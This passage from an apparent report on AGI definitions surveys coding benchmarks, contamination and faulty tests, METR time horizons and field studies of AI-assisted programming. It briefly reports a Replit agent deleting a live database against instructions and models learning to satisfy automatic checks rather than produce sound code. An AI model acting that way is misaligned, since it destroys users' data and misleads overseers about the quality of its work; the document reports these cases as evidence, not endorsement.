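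$$0.366 \times 0.5 + 0.634\,w = 0.454$$

and *w* is about 43%. The same calculation raises GPT-4.5's win rate with undergraduates from 69% to about 80%. Random choices pull every win rate towards 50%, so they made Llama look slightly more convincing than it was and hid part of GPT-4.5's lead.

The calculation is only approximate, because some judges had a reason for choosing ELIZA, such as its rudeness, and weren't just being careless. Jones and Bergen point out that results could change quickly as people's expectations of machines change. If judges learned to recognise GPT-4.5's habits, its win rate would fall even though the model was as capable as before.

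## Can current systems solve the coding problems set for entry-level programmers?

The best models of late 2026 can solve problems much harder than the ones employers set for entry-level programmers, if the problems are self-contained and precisely specified. It is harder to tell how well the models fix bugs in real software, because the main benchmarks for that contain many faulty tasks and the models have seen some of the answers in training.

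### How a coding benchmark works

Each task in a coding benchmark has a written problem and a set of tests, most or all of them hidden from the system. In the simplest case, a test is an input and the output a correct program should produce. The system writes a program, and grading software runs it on each input. The program usually counts as a solution only if it passes every test. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* that companies assess job applicants in a similar way.

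One example is Backspace, a problem of medium difficulty from the contest site Codeforces, which *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) prints in full. You have two strings of letters, *s* and *t*. You type *s* one letter at a time, but in place of any letter you may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen, if there is one. The program must decide whether you can end up with *t*.

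A tempting solution is to check whether the letters of *t* appear in *s* in the right order:

```python
def can_type(s, t):
    found = 0
    for letter in s:
        if found < len(t) and letter == t[found]:
            found += 1
    return found == len(t)
```

If *s* is "ababa" and *t* is "ba", this program correctly answers yes. It also answers yes if *t* is "bb", which is wrong. To get "bb", you would have to remove the "a" between the two b's. If you type that "a", it stays, and if you press Backspace instead, you delete the first "b". Pressing Backspace therefore removes two letters, the one you didn't type and the one before it.

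A correct program can compare the strings from the end, moving back one letter in both when the letters match and two letters in *s* when they don't:

```python
def can_type(s, t):
    i, j = len(s) - 1, len(t) - 1
    while i >= 0 and j >= 0:
        if s[i] == t[j]:
            i, j = i - 1, j - 1
        else:
            i -= 2
    return j < 0
```

The "bb" case is one of four examples printed with the problem, so a careful applicant would notice the mistake. Other mistakes show up only in the hidden tests. A program that tries every combination of key presses would get all four examples right, because the longest has six letters, which gives only 64 combinations. But the strings can have up to 100,000 letters, and the time limit is two seconds. Thirty letters already give more than a billion combinations, so this program would fail on any long hidden test.

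### HumanEval and the number of attempts

HumanEval, the least realistic of the main benchmarks, has 164 short Python problems, with an average of about eight tests per problem. Chen, Tworek and colleagues wrote the problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), because models had already seen many published ones in training. Each problem describes a single function, such as one that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. The researchers compared some of the problems to simple interview questions.

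Chen and colleagues' model Codex, which OpenAI had trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each. The researchers thought a strong student finishing an introductory course would do better. With 100 attempts at each, Codex solved 72%.

To report such results, researchers use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts passes all the tests. They have the model write a larger number of programs, *n*, and count the correct ones, *c*. For each problem,

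$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$, also written C(n, k), is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked at random are all wrong. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at a problem and 5 are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 15/20, or 25%, and

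$$\text{pass@}5 = 1 - \frac{\binom{15}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}} = 1 - \frac{3{,}003}{15{,}504} \approx 81\%$$

The same model has thus solved either a quarter of the problem or most of it, depending on *k*. (A simpler formula, 1 − (1 − c/n)ᵏ, gives 76% here. Chen and colleagues avoided it because it is biased.)

A fair comparison with a job applicant uses pass@1. Pass@5 gives the model credit if any of its five programs works, but finding the working one requires access to the hidden tests, which an applicant doesn't have. For an improved version of Codex, most of the benefit of extra attempts came from this access to the tests. The model solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt and 77.5% with 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the researchers chose, without using the tests, the one program out of 100 that the model rated most probable.

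A model can reasonably write several versions and test them before submitting one, because applicants can do the same.

HumanEval is now too easy to separate the leading models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) says that it reached that point before the newer benchmarks based on real software did, and that its answers were probably in the models' training data.

### APPS and the interview level

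APPS comes closest to defining an interview standard. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 10,000 problems from coding websites and sorted them into three levels:

- **Introductory:** problems that most programmers with one or two years of experience can answer without complicated algorithms, such as counting the vowels in a string.
- **Interview:** harder problems of the kind companies set in technical interviews, which may involve data structures such as trees or graphs.
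- **Competition:** problems at the level of the most advanced school and university contests.

The problems are much wordier than HumanEval's, with an average of 293 words, and the system usually has to write a whole program instead of one function. In 2021, no model that Hendrycks and colleagues tested could solve even 1% of the interview problems. The later GPT-4 result comes from the survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), and CodeChain is a technique for getting better programs out of a model:

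| System, one attempt | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo (2021) | 3.9% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Codex (2021) | 4.1% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| GPT-4 with CodeChain | 71.1% | 55.0% | 23.3% |

Developers seem to have stopped reporting APPS scores, and none is available for the leading models of late 2026. A 2022 forecasting question on Metaculus about the best score on the introductory problems was due to be resolved at the end of 2025 but was still unresolved in mid-2026. We therefore have to judge whether current models meet the interview standard from their results on harder problems.

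### Programming contests

Contest organisers write new problems for each event, so a model that enters a live contest can't have memorised the answers. In 2022 AlphaCode, a system built by Li and colleagues, ranked on average in the top 54.3% in simulations of ten recent Codeforces contests, roughly the level of an average contestant.

Three years later, at the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, while the best student team solved 11. The system solved 11 problems on the first try and the hardest on the ninth, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison (2025). Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second among the university teams.

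In July 2026, OpenAI entered the AtCoder World Tour Finals, where 12 of the world's best competitive programmers met in Japan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that no human solved, and scored 8,300 points against the runner-up's 4,300. The system was stuck on the two hardest problems for hours, so it wasn't simply recalling solutions. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) describes how OpenAI also won the other division, in which contestants look for the best solution they can find to an open-ended problem. A human had narrowly won that division the year before.

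Contest results can still overstate a system's ability, because the rules often allow many submissions. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, tested an Nvidia system on the problems of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students, before the organisers published them. The system scored 535.4 out of 600, and the best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and unsupervised, but the system had the same limits on time and submissions as the contestants.

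Allowing repeated submissions raised the score a great deal. An earlier version of the system had scored 304 on the 2025 problems with one program for each. When it could submit 50 programs per problem and learn from the scores of earlier ones, it scored 502, well above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3. Human contestants may also submit 50 times, so the method is fair in an olympiad, but it is a poor way to compare the system with an applicant who hands in one answer.

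Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) removes this advantage. Each model works as an agent on 18 problems from three years of the olympiad. It can compile its code, run the examples and write tests of its own, but it has no internet access and receives no score until it has finished. Only its final program counts. On 19 November 2026, these were some of the results:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% |
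| GPT-6 Astra | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 90.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.6% |

The organisers released the 2026 problems only after the developers had trained these models, so the perfect scores didn't come from memorised answers. Astra needed about half an hour and $6.50 per test.

### Bug reports from real software

Contest problems are difficult but self-contained. Przemysław Dębiak, who won the human-versus-AI contest in 2025, said the AtCoder problems take a lot of thought but relatively little code. Programmers at work spend much of their time on code that somebody else wrote, working from a bug report that may be incomplete.

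SWE-bench, introduced in 2023, tests this kind of work. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives a bug report or feature request and the project's code as it stood before the fix. It must change the code without seeing the tests, which check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works. In 2024, experienced engineers reviewed the tasks for OpenAI, which published a set of 500 that seemed fair, called SWE-bench Verified.

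The first scores were tiny. Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the original tasks in October 2023, according to Codesota's *SWE-bench*. Kadam gives the best score on the Verified set as 97% on 1 September 2026. By then, researchers had developed several harder successors:

| Benchmark | What is different | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Longer and harder tasks | 80.3% |
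| DeepSWE | New problems and tests, written by people | 70% (GPT-5.5) |
| Senior SWE-Bench, basic score | Harder tasks, including open-ended features | 56.8% (GPT-5.5) |
| Senior SWE-Bench, with quality | The code must also be well designed | 29.1% (Claude Fable 5) |
| SWE-bench CLI | Changes across several files | 16.6% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The DeepSWE figure comes from *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, and the autumn 2026 SWE-bench CLI figure comes from Snorkel AI. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives the Senior SWE-Bench results as of July, before the release of Astra and Gemini 4. GPT-5.5 had the highest basic score on that benchmark, 56.8%, but its score fell to 15.9% when quality also counted.

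Low scores on these successors don't show that models fall short of an entry-level programmer. Their makers set out to find tasks that the best models couldn't do, and many junior programmers might fail them too. The older SWE-bench sets are more relevant to the entry level, but their scores have other problems.

### Leaked answers

SWE-bench tasks come from public code, which AI developers also use to train their models, so a model may have already seen the bug, the discussion and the human fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all three models tested could recall the fixes for some tasks from memory. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a bug report and the exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

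OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, but the bug report didn't. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced a setting of that name. A newly hired programmer couldn't have known this from the task.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) treats models' lower scores on SWE-bench Pro as a sign of contamination. Leading models scored about 23% on Pro when it came out, while comparable models scored over 70% on the Verified set. The paper concedes that Pro's tasks are also longer and harder, so leaked answers can account for only part of the gap. The gap also closed quickly, with the best score on Pro reaching 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had found leaks from Pro to be rarer and less complete than from Verified, which suggests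 that much of the gain was real, though answers could have leaked since.

A model can also find the answer during the test if the project's version history still includes later changes, because the human fix is among them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how its testers prevent this by deleting the later history and cutting off network access.

### Faulty tests

Wrong programs can pass if the tests are too weak. Hendrycks and colleagues checked 12 APPS problems that had only two tests each and that GPT-Neo had apparently solved. Eight of the solutions were wrong. If the answer is always yes or no, a program that guesses has a one-in-four chance of passing two tests. This affected less than 1% of the problems with two tests, but Li and colleagues estimated that 30% to 60% of the programs that passed in earlier contest collections were wrong. They reduced the figure to 4% in their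 own collection, CodeContests, by adding tests.

Tests can also be too strict. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected programs listed as correct. Some problems allow several right answers, but the tests accept only one.

The same fault is common in tests taken from real software, because the programmers who wrote them were checking one particular fix. OpenAI audited 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report did not mention, so a correct fix that used any other name would fail.

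That makes about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set, which casts doubt on the 97% score. A system with that score fails only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 were flawed, it passed about 67 others that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to pass by legitimate means. It may have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it could also have memorized them during training.

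OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro in February 2026 and later audited it too. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation to use it. An automated review, with a researcher making the final decisions, had counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers had counted 249. *One to More, More to One* (2026) was more cautious, removing only the 113 tasks (15%) for which somebody had published specific evidence of a fault.

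Some broken tasks raise the score. The engineers thought that the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks was weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. Because other broken tasks lower the score, we can't correct it simply by subtracting the broken tasks.

Even sound tests check only what a program does. Developers often train models by rewarding programs that pass an automatic check, which can teach the models to satisfy the check and nothing more. Kadam's review of 628 studies found examples including fixes that satisfied a code-checking tool but not human reviewers, and models that learned to write trivial code. In Kadam's own experiments, leading agents wrote code that worked but was insecure on about four in ten tasks in a security benchmark called SusVibes. An interviewer who read the code might spot a flaw like this that tests of its output would not detect.

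### Has a model met the interview standard?

Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra have almost certainly met the interview standard, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 very probably have too. The evidence is indirect because it comes from olympiad problems instead of APPS interview problems. But Hendrycks and colleagues ranked olympiad problems at their highest level, above interview questions, and these models solved all or nearly all of them with one final program per problem. The flaws of SWE-bench don't affect this result, and the 2026 problems were too new for the models to have memorised.

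Hendrycks and colleagues did not say how many interview problems a successful applicant should solve. That omission would matter for a model that solved about half of them, as GPT-4 did with CodeChain, but it hardly matters for models with perfect or near-perfect scores on harder problems.

The olympiad results don't show whether weaker models can solve entry-level problems. GPT-6 Luna scored 55.6%, but it might still solve almost every interview problem, since a programmer can do well in interviews and struggle at an olympiad. Testing such models would require a set of new interview-level problems.

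One objection is that success on a benchmark shows only that a model is good at benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at the research organisation Epoch AI, partly answered this on Epoch AI's podcast. He said he was pretty sure that models with high scores on a science benchmark could also answer other questions of the same type, though this does not mean they can do all of a scientist's work. Interview problems, like contest problems, are short, self-contained and checked by tests, so the same reasoning supports the claim that models that do well on contest problems can also solve interview problems. It gives much less support for the claim that they can do a programmer's job.

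Program length is not the main obstacle to that second step. On the same podcast, Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski described MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model must recreate an existing program without seeing its code. The model can read the manual and run the original any number of times, so it can always check what its own version should do. Models recreated a text-formatting program of about 16,000 lines, a task Adamczewski guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. A junior programmer's tasks are usually much smaller, but few of them come with a finished program to copy.

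## Can they do an entry-level programmer's job?

AI agents can now do much of the coding in an entry-level programmer's job, including tasks longer than a beginner would usually get. But the evidence on the other parts of the job is weaker or unfavourable.

Suppose a new programmer at an online shop is asked to "let customers download their orders". She first has to clarify details such as whether cancelled orders count and whether customers want a spreadsheet or a PDF. Then she has to find where the change belongs in a very large body of code that other people wrote. A colleague reviews her work and asks her to reuse an existing function. A week later the download fails for a customer with 200,000 orders, and she has to work out why. By her sixth month she knows which parts of the code break easily and whom to ask about payments, so a similar request takes her less time.

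Benchmarks cover little of an entry-level programmer's job. Even in SWE-bench, nobody answers the model's questions, reviews its fix or asks it to change the same code again a month later.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how much an agent can do alone by its *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task, not the time the agent takes. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

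METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the probability of success to the logarithm of the task's length:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta \log_2(h/t)}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and the slope *β* sets how sharply the chance of success falls each time the length doubles.

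A hypothetical agent with a four-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 would have about a 77% chance of completing a one-hour task. Four hours halved twice is one hour, so log₂(4/1) is 2, the exponent is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^−1.2). For a 16-hour task, which is four hours doubled twice, the probability falls to about 23%.

An employer would want a success rate above 50%. The same agent reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, and 99% only on tasks of about 70 seconds or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

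The curve also doesn't show how much GPT-5's reliability varied between tasks of similar length. Its horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

Time horizons are better than most benchmark scores for comparing AI systems with a new programmer. The people METR pays to do the tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, so a beginner might take longer. But they start without knowing the project, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code would often finish sooner.

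However, METR designed these tasks to be self-contained and precise, so that software can grade them. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are graded on the overall quality of their work instead of by an automatic check. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence that an agent can write and debug code alone, but little evidence that it can clarify a request or satisfy a reviewer.

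### How long are the tasks now?

In early 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In January, Cotra predicted that the record would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast had been much too low.

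The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. Few tasks remain that the model always fails, so METR can hardly tell how much further the model's ability extends. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

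The human times are uncertain too. The test suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. Three analyses show how much such choices matter:

- In March, METR (2026) examined its own modelling assumptions and found that one correction might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no cut to 60%.
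- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, took account of people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could also move them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 12-hour horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.
- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

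Fithian's result matters more for the history of the trend than for today's models, which passed 30 minutes long ago. Of the other corrections, some raise the estimate and others lower it. The exact figure isn't crucial to the entry-level question, because even 5.3 hours of an experienced programmer's work is most of a working day.

METR published a larger update in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. But newer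 models such as Claude Opus 5.5 had improved within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on such tasks. Few employers would give a junior programmer this kind of work, so poor results on it don't show that a model is less capable than one.

### Real tasks inside companies

Companies' own records show how agents do on real work rather than tests. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

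OpenAI's November sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that in October the company's agents completed without help 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

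In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argued that such data contradict forecasts based on METR's chart. Naam compared the 80% horizons at OpenAI and Google with one extrapolated from METR's data and a general index of AI ability. The extrapolated horizon for 1 September was 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

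These numbers look terrible for a junior programmer, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete as given. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, for example because an employee forgot to give the agent access to a file, even a perfect agent could not complete more than 80% of them, however short the rest were. Naam's article responds to this objection, among others. Researchers at AI companies also do harder work than most beginners.

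OpenAI's two figures suggest that task length is not the main problem. On the curve used above, with a slope of 0.6, success would fall from 80% on a 12-minute task to about 28% on a three-hour task, which is 15 times as long. But OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks. If the figures are comparable, length predicts failure less well than the curve implies, and the kind of task and the information that comes with it probably matter more.

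Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that led its index of AI ability. Epoch's staff do research, so its standard differs from that of an entry-level programming job. The result still shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and produce work that an employer would not accept from its staff.

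### Do programmers get more done with AI?

Field studies mostly measure how much AI helps programmers, not whether it could replace them. A tool can save an expert hours without being able to do any job alone. The studies are still useful because they take place in real codebases, which present some of the difficulties that benchmarks leave out.

In the best-known trial, by Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025), 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in large projects they knew well. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

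The developers' mistake shows that even sincere testimonials can report a speed-up that did not happen. But the trial tested early-2025 models against experts working on projects they knew well. It did not compare the tools with a beginner who has never seen the project.

METR began a follow-up later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers who had been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI helps most on those tasks, the results understate its benefit.

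A later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The newer model thus helped people substantially more on this task, but the pilot didn't measure how either group would have done without AI.

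### What happened when a company doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within 12 months. Output meant the number of merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers across the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

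The company achieved the doubling it wanted, with the average active developer's monthly pull requests rising from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among developers whose use stayed the same. For example, if one developer's output rose by 30% and the comparison group's rose by 10%, they would attribute an increase of about 18% to AI (1.30/1.10 ≈ 1.18).

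By this method, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with further use. The main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use in April 2026. The effect on the whole company could be between that figure and the full 2.09-fold rise, because the estimate excludes gains from AI that reached everyone in the same month, such as those from better models.

The gain was similar for junior and senior engineers but depended strongly on the code. In projects started since 2022, adopting AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. He and colleagues see this as consistent with METR's 2025 slowdown, which also involved mature projects. A new programmer often has to work in just this sort of old code, with its undocumented decisions and unfamiliar conventions. (The newer projects also used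 more modern technology, so age may not be the whole explanation.)

By the end, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Each still had a human developer as its author, so the figure doesn't show that AI did 90% of the job. The work also moved to the reviewers. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer handled about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI programs reviewed 84%, up from 19%.

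Code quality did not collapse, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. The added pull requests were bigger than before, so people had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. But these measures can miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard their estimate as an upper bound for the industry because this company put no limit on AI spending and had many new projects.

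Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a larger gap between writing code and delivering software. AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. At the 180% figure, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before. Someone still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to users, and faster coding does not speed up those steps by the same amount.

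### What developers report

Developers' accounts differ widely, even for the same generation of models. In a late-2025 online discussion of whether AGI had arrived, one software developer wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 could do "maybe half my job" and was "utterly incapable of the other half". The developer worked on especially difficult software and still called the model "a very large piece of a general intelligence", but said it lacked the ability to work without much guidance.

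Someone else in the discussion replied that a model might struggle simply because nobody had given it the training and support a person would get. The point is reasonable, since new hires need months of help before they can work alone, but it is weaker if the model needs the same help again on every task.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in January 2026 that the share of work done through agents had risen from about 20% to 80% within weeks. He described the agents' mistakes as those of a "slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev". They acted on wrong assumptions without checking them and did not ask for clarification when they needed it. Asking questions is one of the first things a good junior programmer learns to do, so the agents fell short of a good junior in that respect.

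Some of the most impressive feats avoid this weakness. Cotra mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler (a program that translates C code into processor instructions), work that would take people weeks or months. In these tasks, as with the programs that models recreated in MirrorCode, the agent can find out exactly what its version should do. Nobody has written down what the online shop's customers want from a download button.

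Agents have also done damage that few beginners would. In July 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted the live database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it not to make any changes. A participant in the late-2025 discussion complained that leading models still routinely deleted people's home directories, the folders that hold their personal files.

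"Routinely" is one person's impression, and we can't tell from anecdotes how often this happens. People delete databases by accident too, but an agent may do far more tasks than a person, so even rare mistakes add up. If an agent did 20 tasks a day for 250 days and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a destructive mistake on each, it would make about five a year. A 50% or even an 80% time horizon doesn't measure this risk, because it counts a deleted database the same as a harmless failure.

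Employers can reduce the danger by restricting an agent's permissions and keeping backups. They take the same precautions with new employees, who are seldom allowed to delete a live database.

### Why junior hiring is weak evidence

If AI could do an entry-level programmer's job, employers might hire fewer entry-level programmers, and in the United States they have. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025, while employment of older developers held up better.

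The timing alone makes the decline weak evidence of AI's ability, because it began around the end of 2022, when no model could do anything like the job. Almost a year later, scores on SWE-bench were still close to zero. Interest rates had also risen sharply in 2022, and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to separate such company-wide shocks from the effect of AI, and still found a gap between younger and older workers. But even if AI caused the entire gap, that would not show that AI can do the whole job.

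If AI made each of a company's ten programmers 25% more productive, eight could do the work of ten, and the company might save money by not replacing two juniors who leave. No AI system has taken over a junior's job in this case, since the remaining eight programmers do the work with better tools. Managers may also stop hiring because they *expect* AI to improve, or to free up money for AI subscriptions.

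Companies could keep hiring junior programmers even if AI were fully capable of the job. Cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it, and a company that never hires juniors will eventually run out of seniors. Employers also need someone who can take responsibility when things go wrong. Neither a rise nor a fall in junior hiring would therefore prove whether AI can do the work.

### Which parts of the job can agents do?

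The evidence is strongest for writing code and weakest for the parts of the job that involve other people or take months:

| Part of the job | Can agents do it alone? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for a clear request | Yes, often beyond entry level | Time horizons of at least several hours |
| Work in a large codebase | Partly | Smaller gains in older projects |
| Fix what breaks | Partly | Success on long debugging tasks, but some destructive mistakes |
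| Clarify a vague request | Not reliably | Developers' reports of unchecked assumptions |
| Respond to review | Not established | Studies of people who use AI |
| Learn over months | Not shown | No long-term study of an agent in one job |

The evidence for "partly" on large codebases is indirect, because He and colleagues measured how much AI helps people who already work on them. An agent might be better than a newcomer to an old project even if it is no better than an expert. Agents can search a million lines of code in minutes, far faster than a new hire, but they can't find the reason for a decision there if nobody wrote it down.

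According to He and colleagues, after the company set its target, pull requests with the AI label received about 9% more human comments than others of similar size and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval and merging. Reviewers did not send them back for changes more often. But the pull requests had human authors, who may have interpreted the reviewers' comments for the AI or made the corrections themselves.

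The clearest difference between an agent and a new employee is learning. An agent can write notes about a project and read them at the start of its next session, which helps somewhat with facts such as where the payment code is. But none of these studies shows an agent getting steadily better at one job over several months. In the company that doubled its output, gains grew as developers accumulated experience with AI, but this isn't evidence that the AI learned. The developers may have learned to use it better, or productive developers may simply have used it more.

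None of these studies compared agents with beginners, who also make mistakes, so they don't show how good an agent has to be to do a beginner's job. To test this directly, a company could send requests from the same queue to agents and newly hired programmers for six months, let both ask questions, and hide from reviewers who wrote each change. It would compare how many requests each group finished, how much of the reviewers' time each took and any damage each caused, and check whether each did better in the sixth month than in the first.

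## Which formal AGI tests combine conversation with coding?

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus comes closest to a formal version of the conversation-and-coding definition. Forecasters predict when a single AI system will be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, solve interview-level programming problems, answer questions in many academic subjects and build a model car. No system is known to have done all four. Another Metaculus question, about "weakly general" AI, has easier conditions and doesn't require coding. People disagree about how many of those conditions current models have met.

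### Barnett's question

Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked forecasters for the date of the first public announcement of such a system. A copy of *When will the first general AI system be devised* on the prediction market Manifold gives these conditions:

1. The system can reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test in which the participants may send text, images and audio files. The judges have instructions to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the human participants, and to unmask the machine.
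2. With suitable robotic hardware and instructions that a person could read, it can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or an equivalent model.
3. It scores at least 75% on every task, and at least 90% on average, in a set of questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. This set, usually called MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.
4. With a single attempt at each, it passes every test for at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS.

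One demonstration is enough to pass the Turing test or the car task. Barnett opened the question in August 2020, but the coding condition uses APPS, which came out in 2021, so that condition must have been added later.

Requiring at least 75% in every subject makes the knowledge test harder to pass than requiring only the average. A model that scored 92% in 56 subjects and 70% in the last would average 91.6% and still fail.

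All four abilities must belong to "a single unified software system". The system should be integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on a knowledge question, or to report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. This excludes a bundle of specialised programs like MIRI's "Kludge AI".

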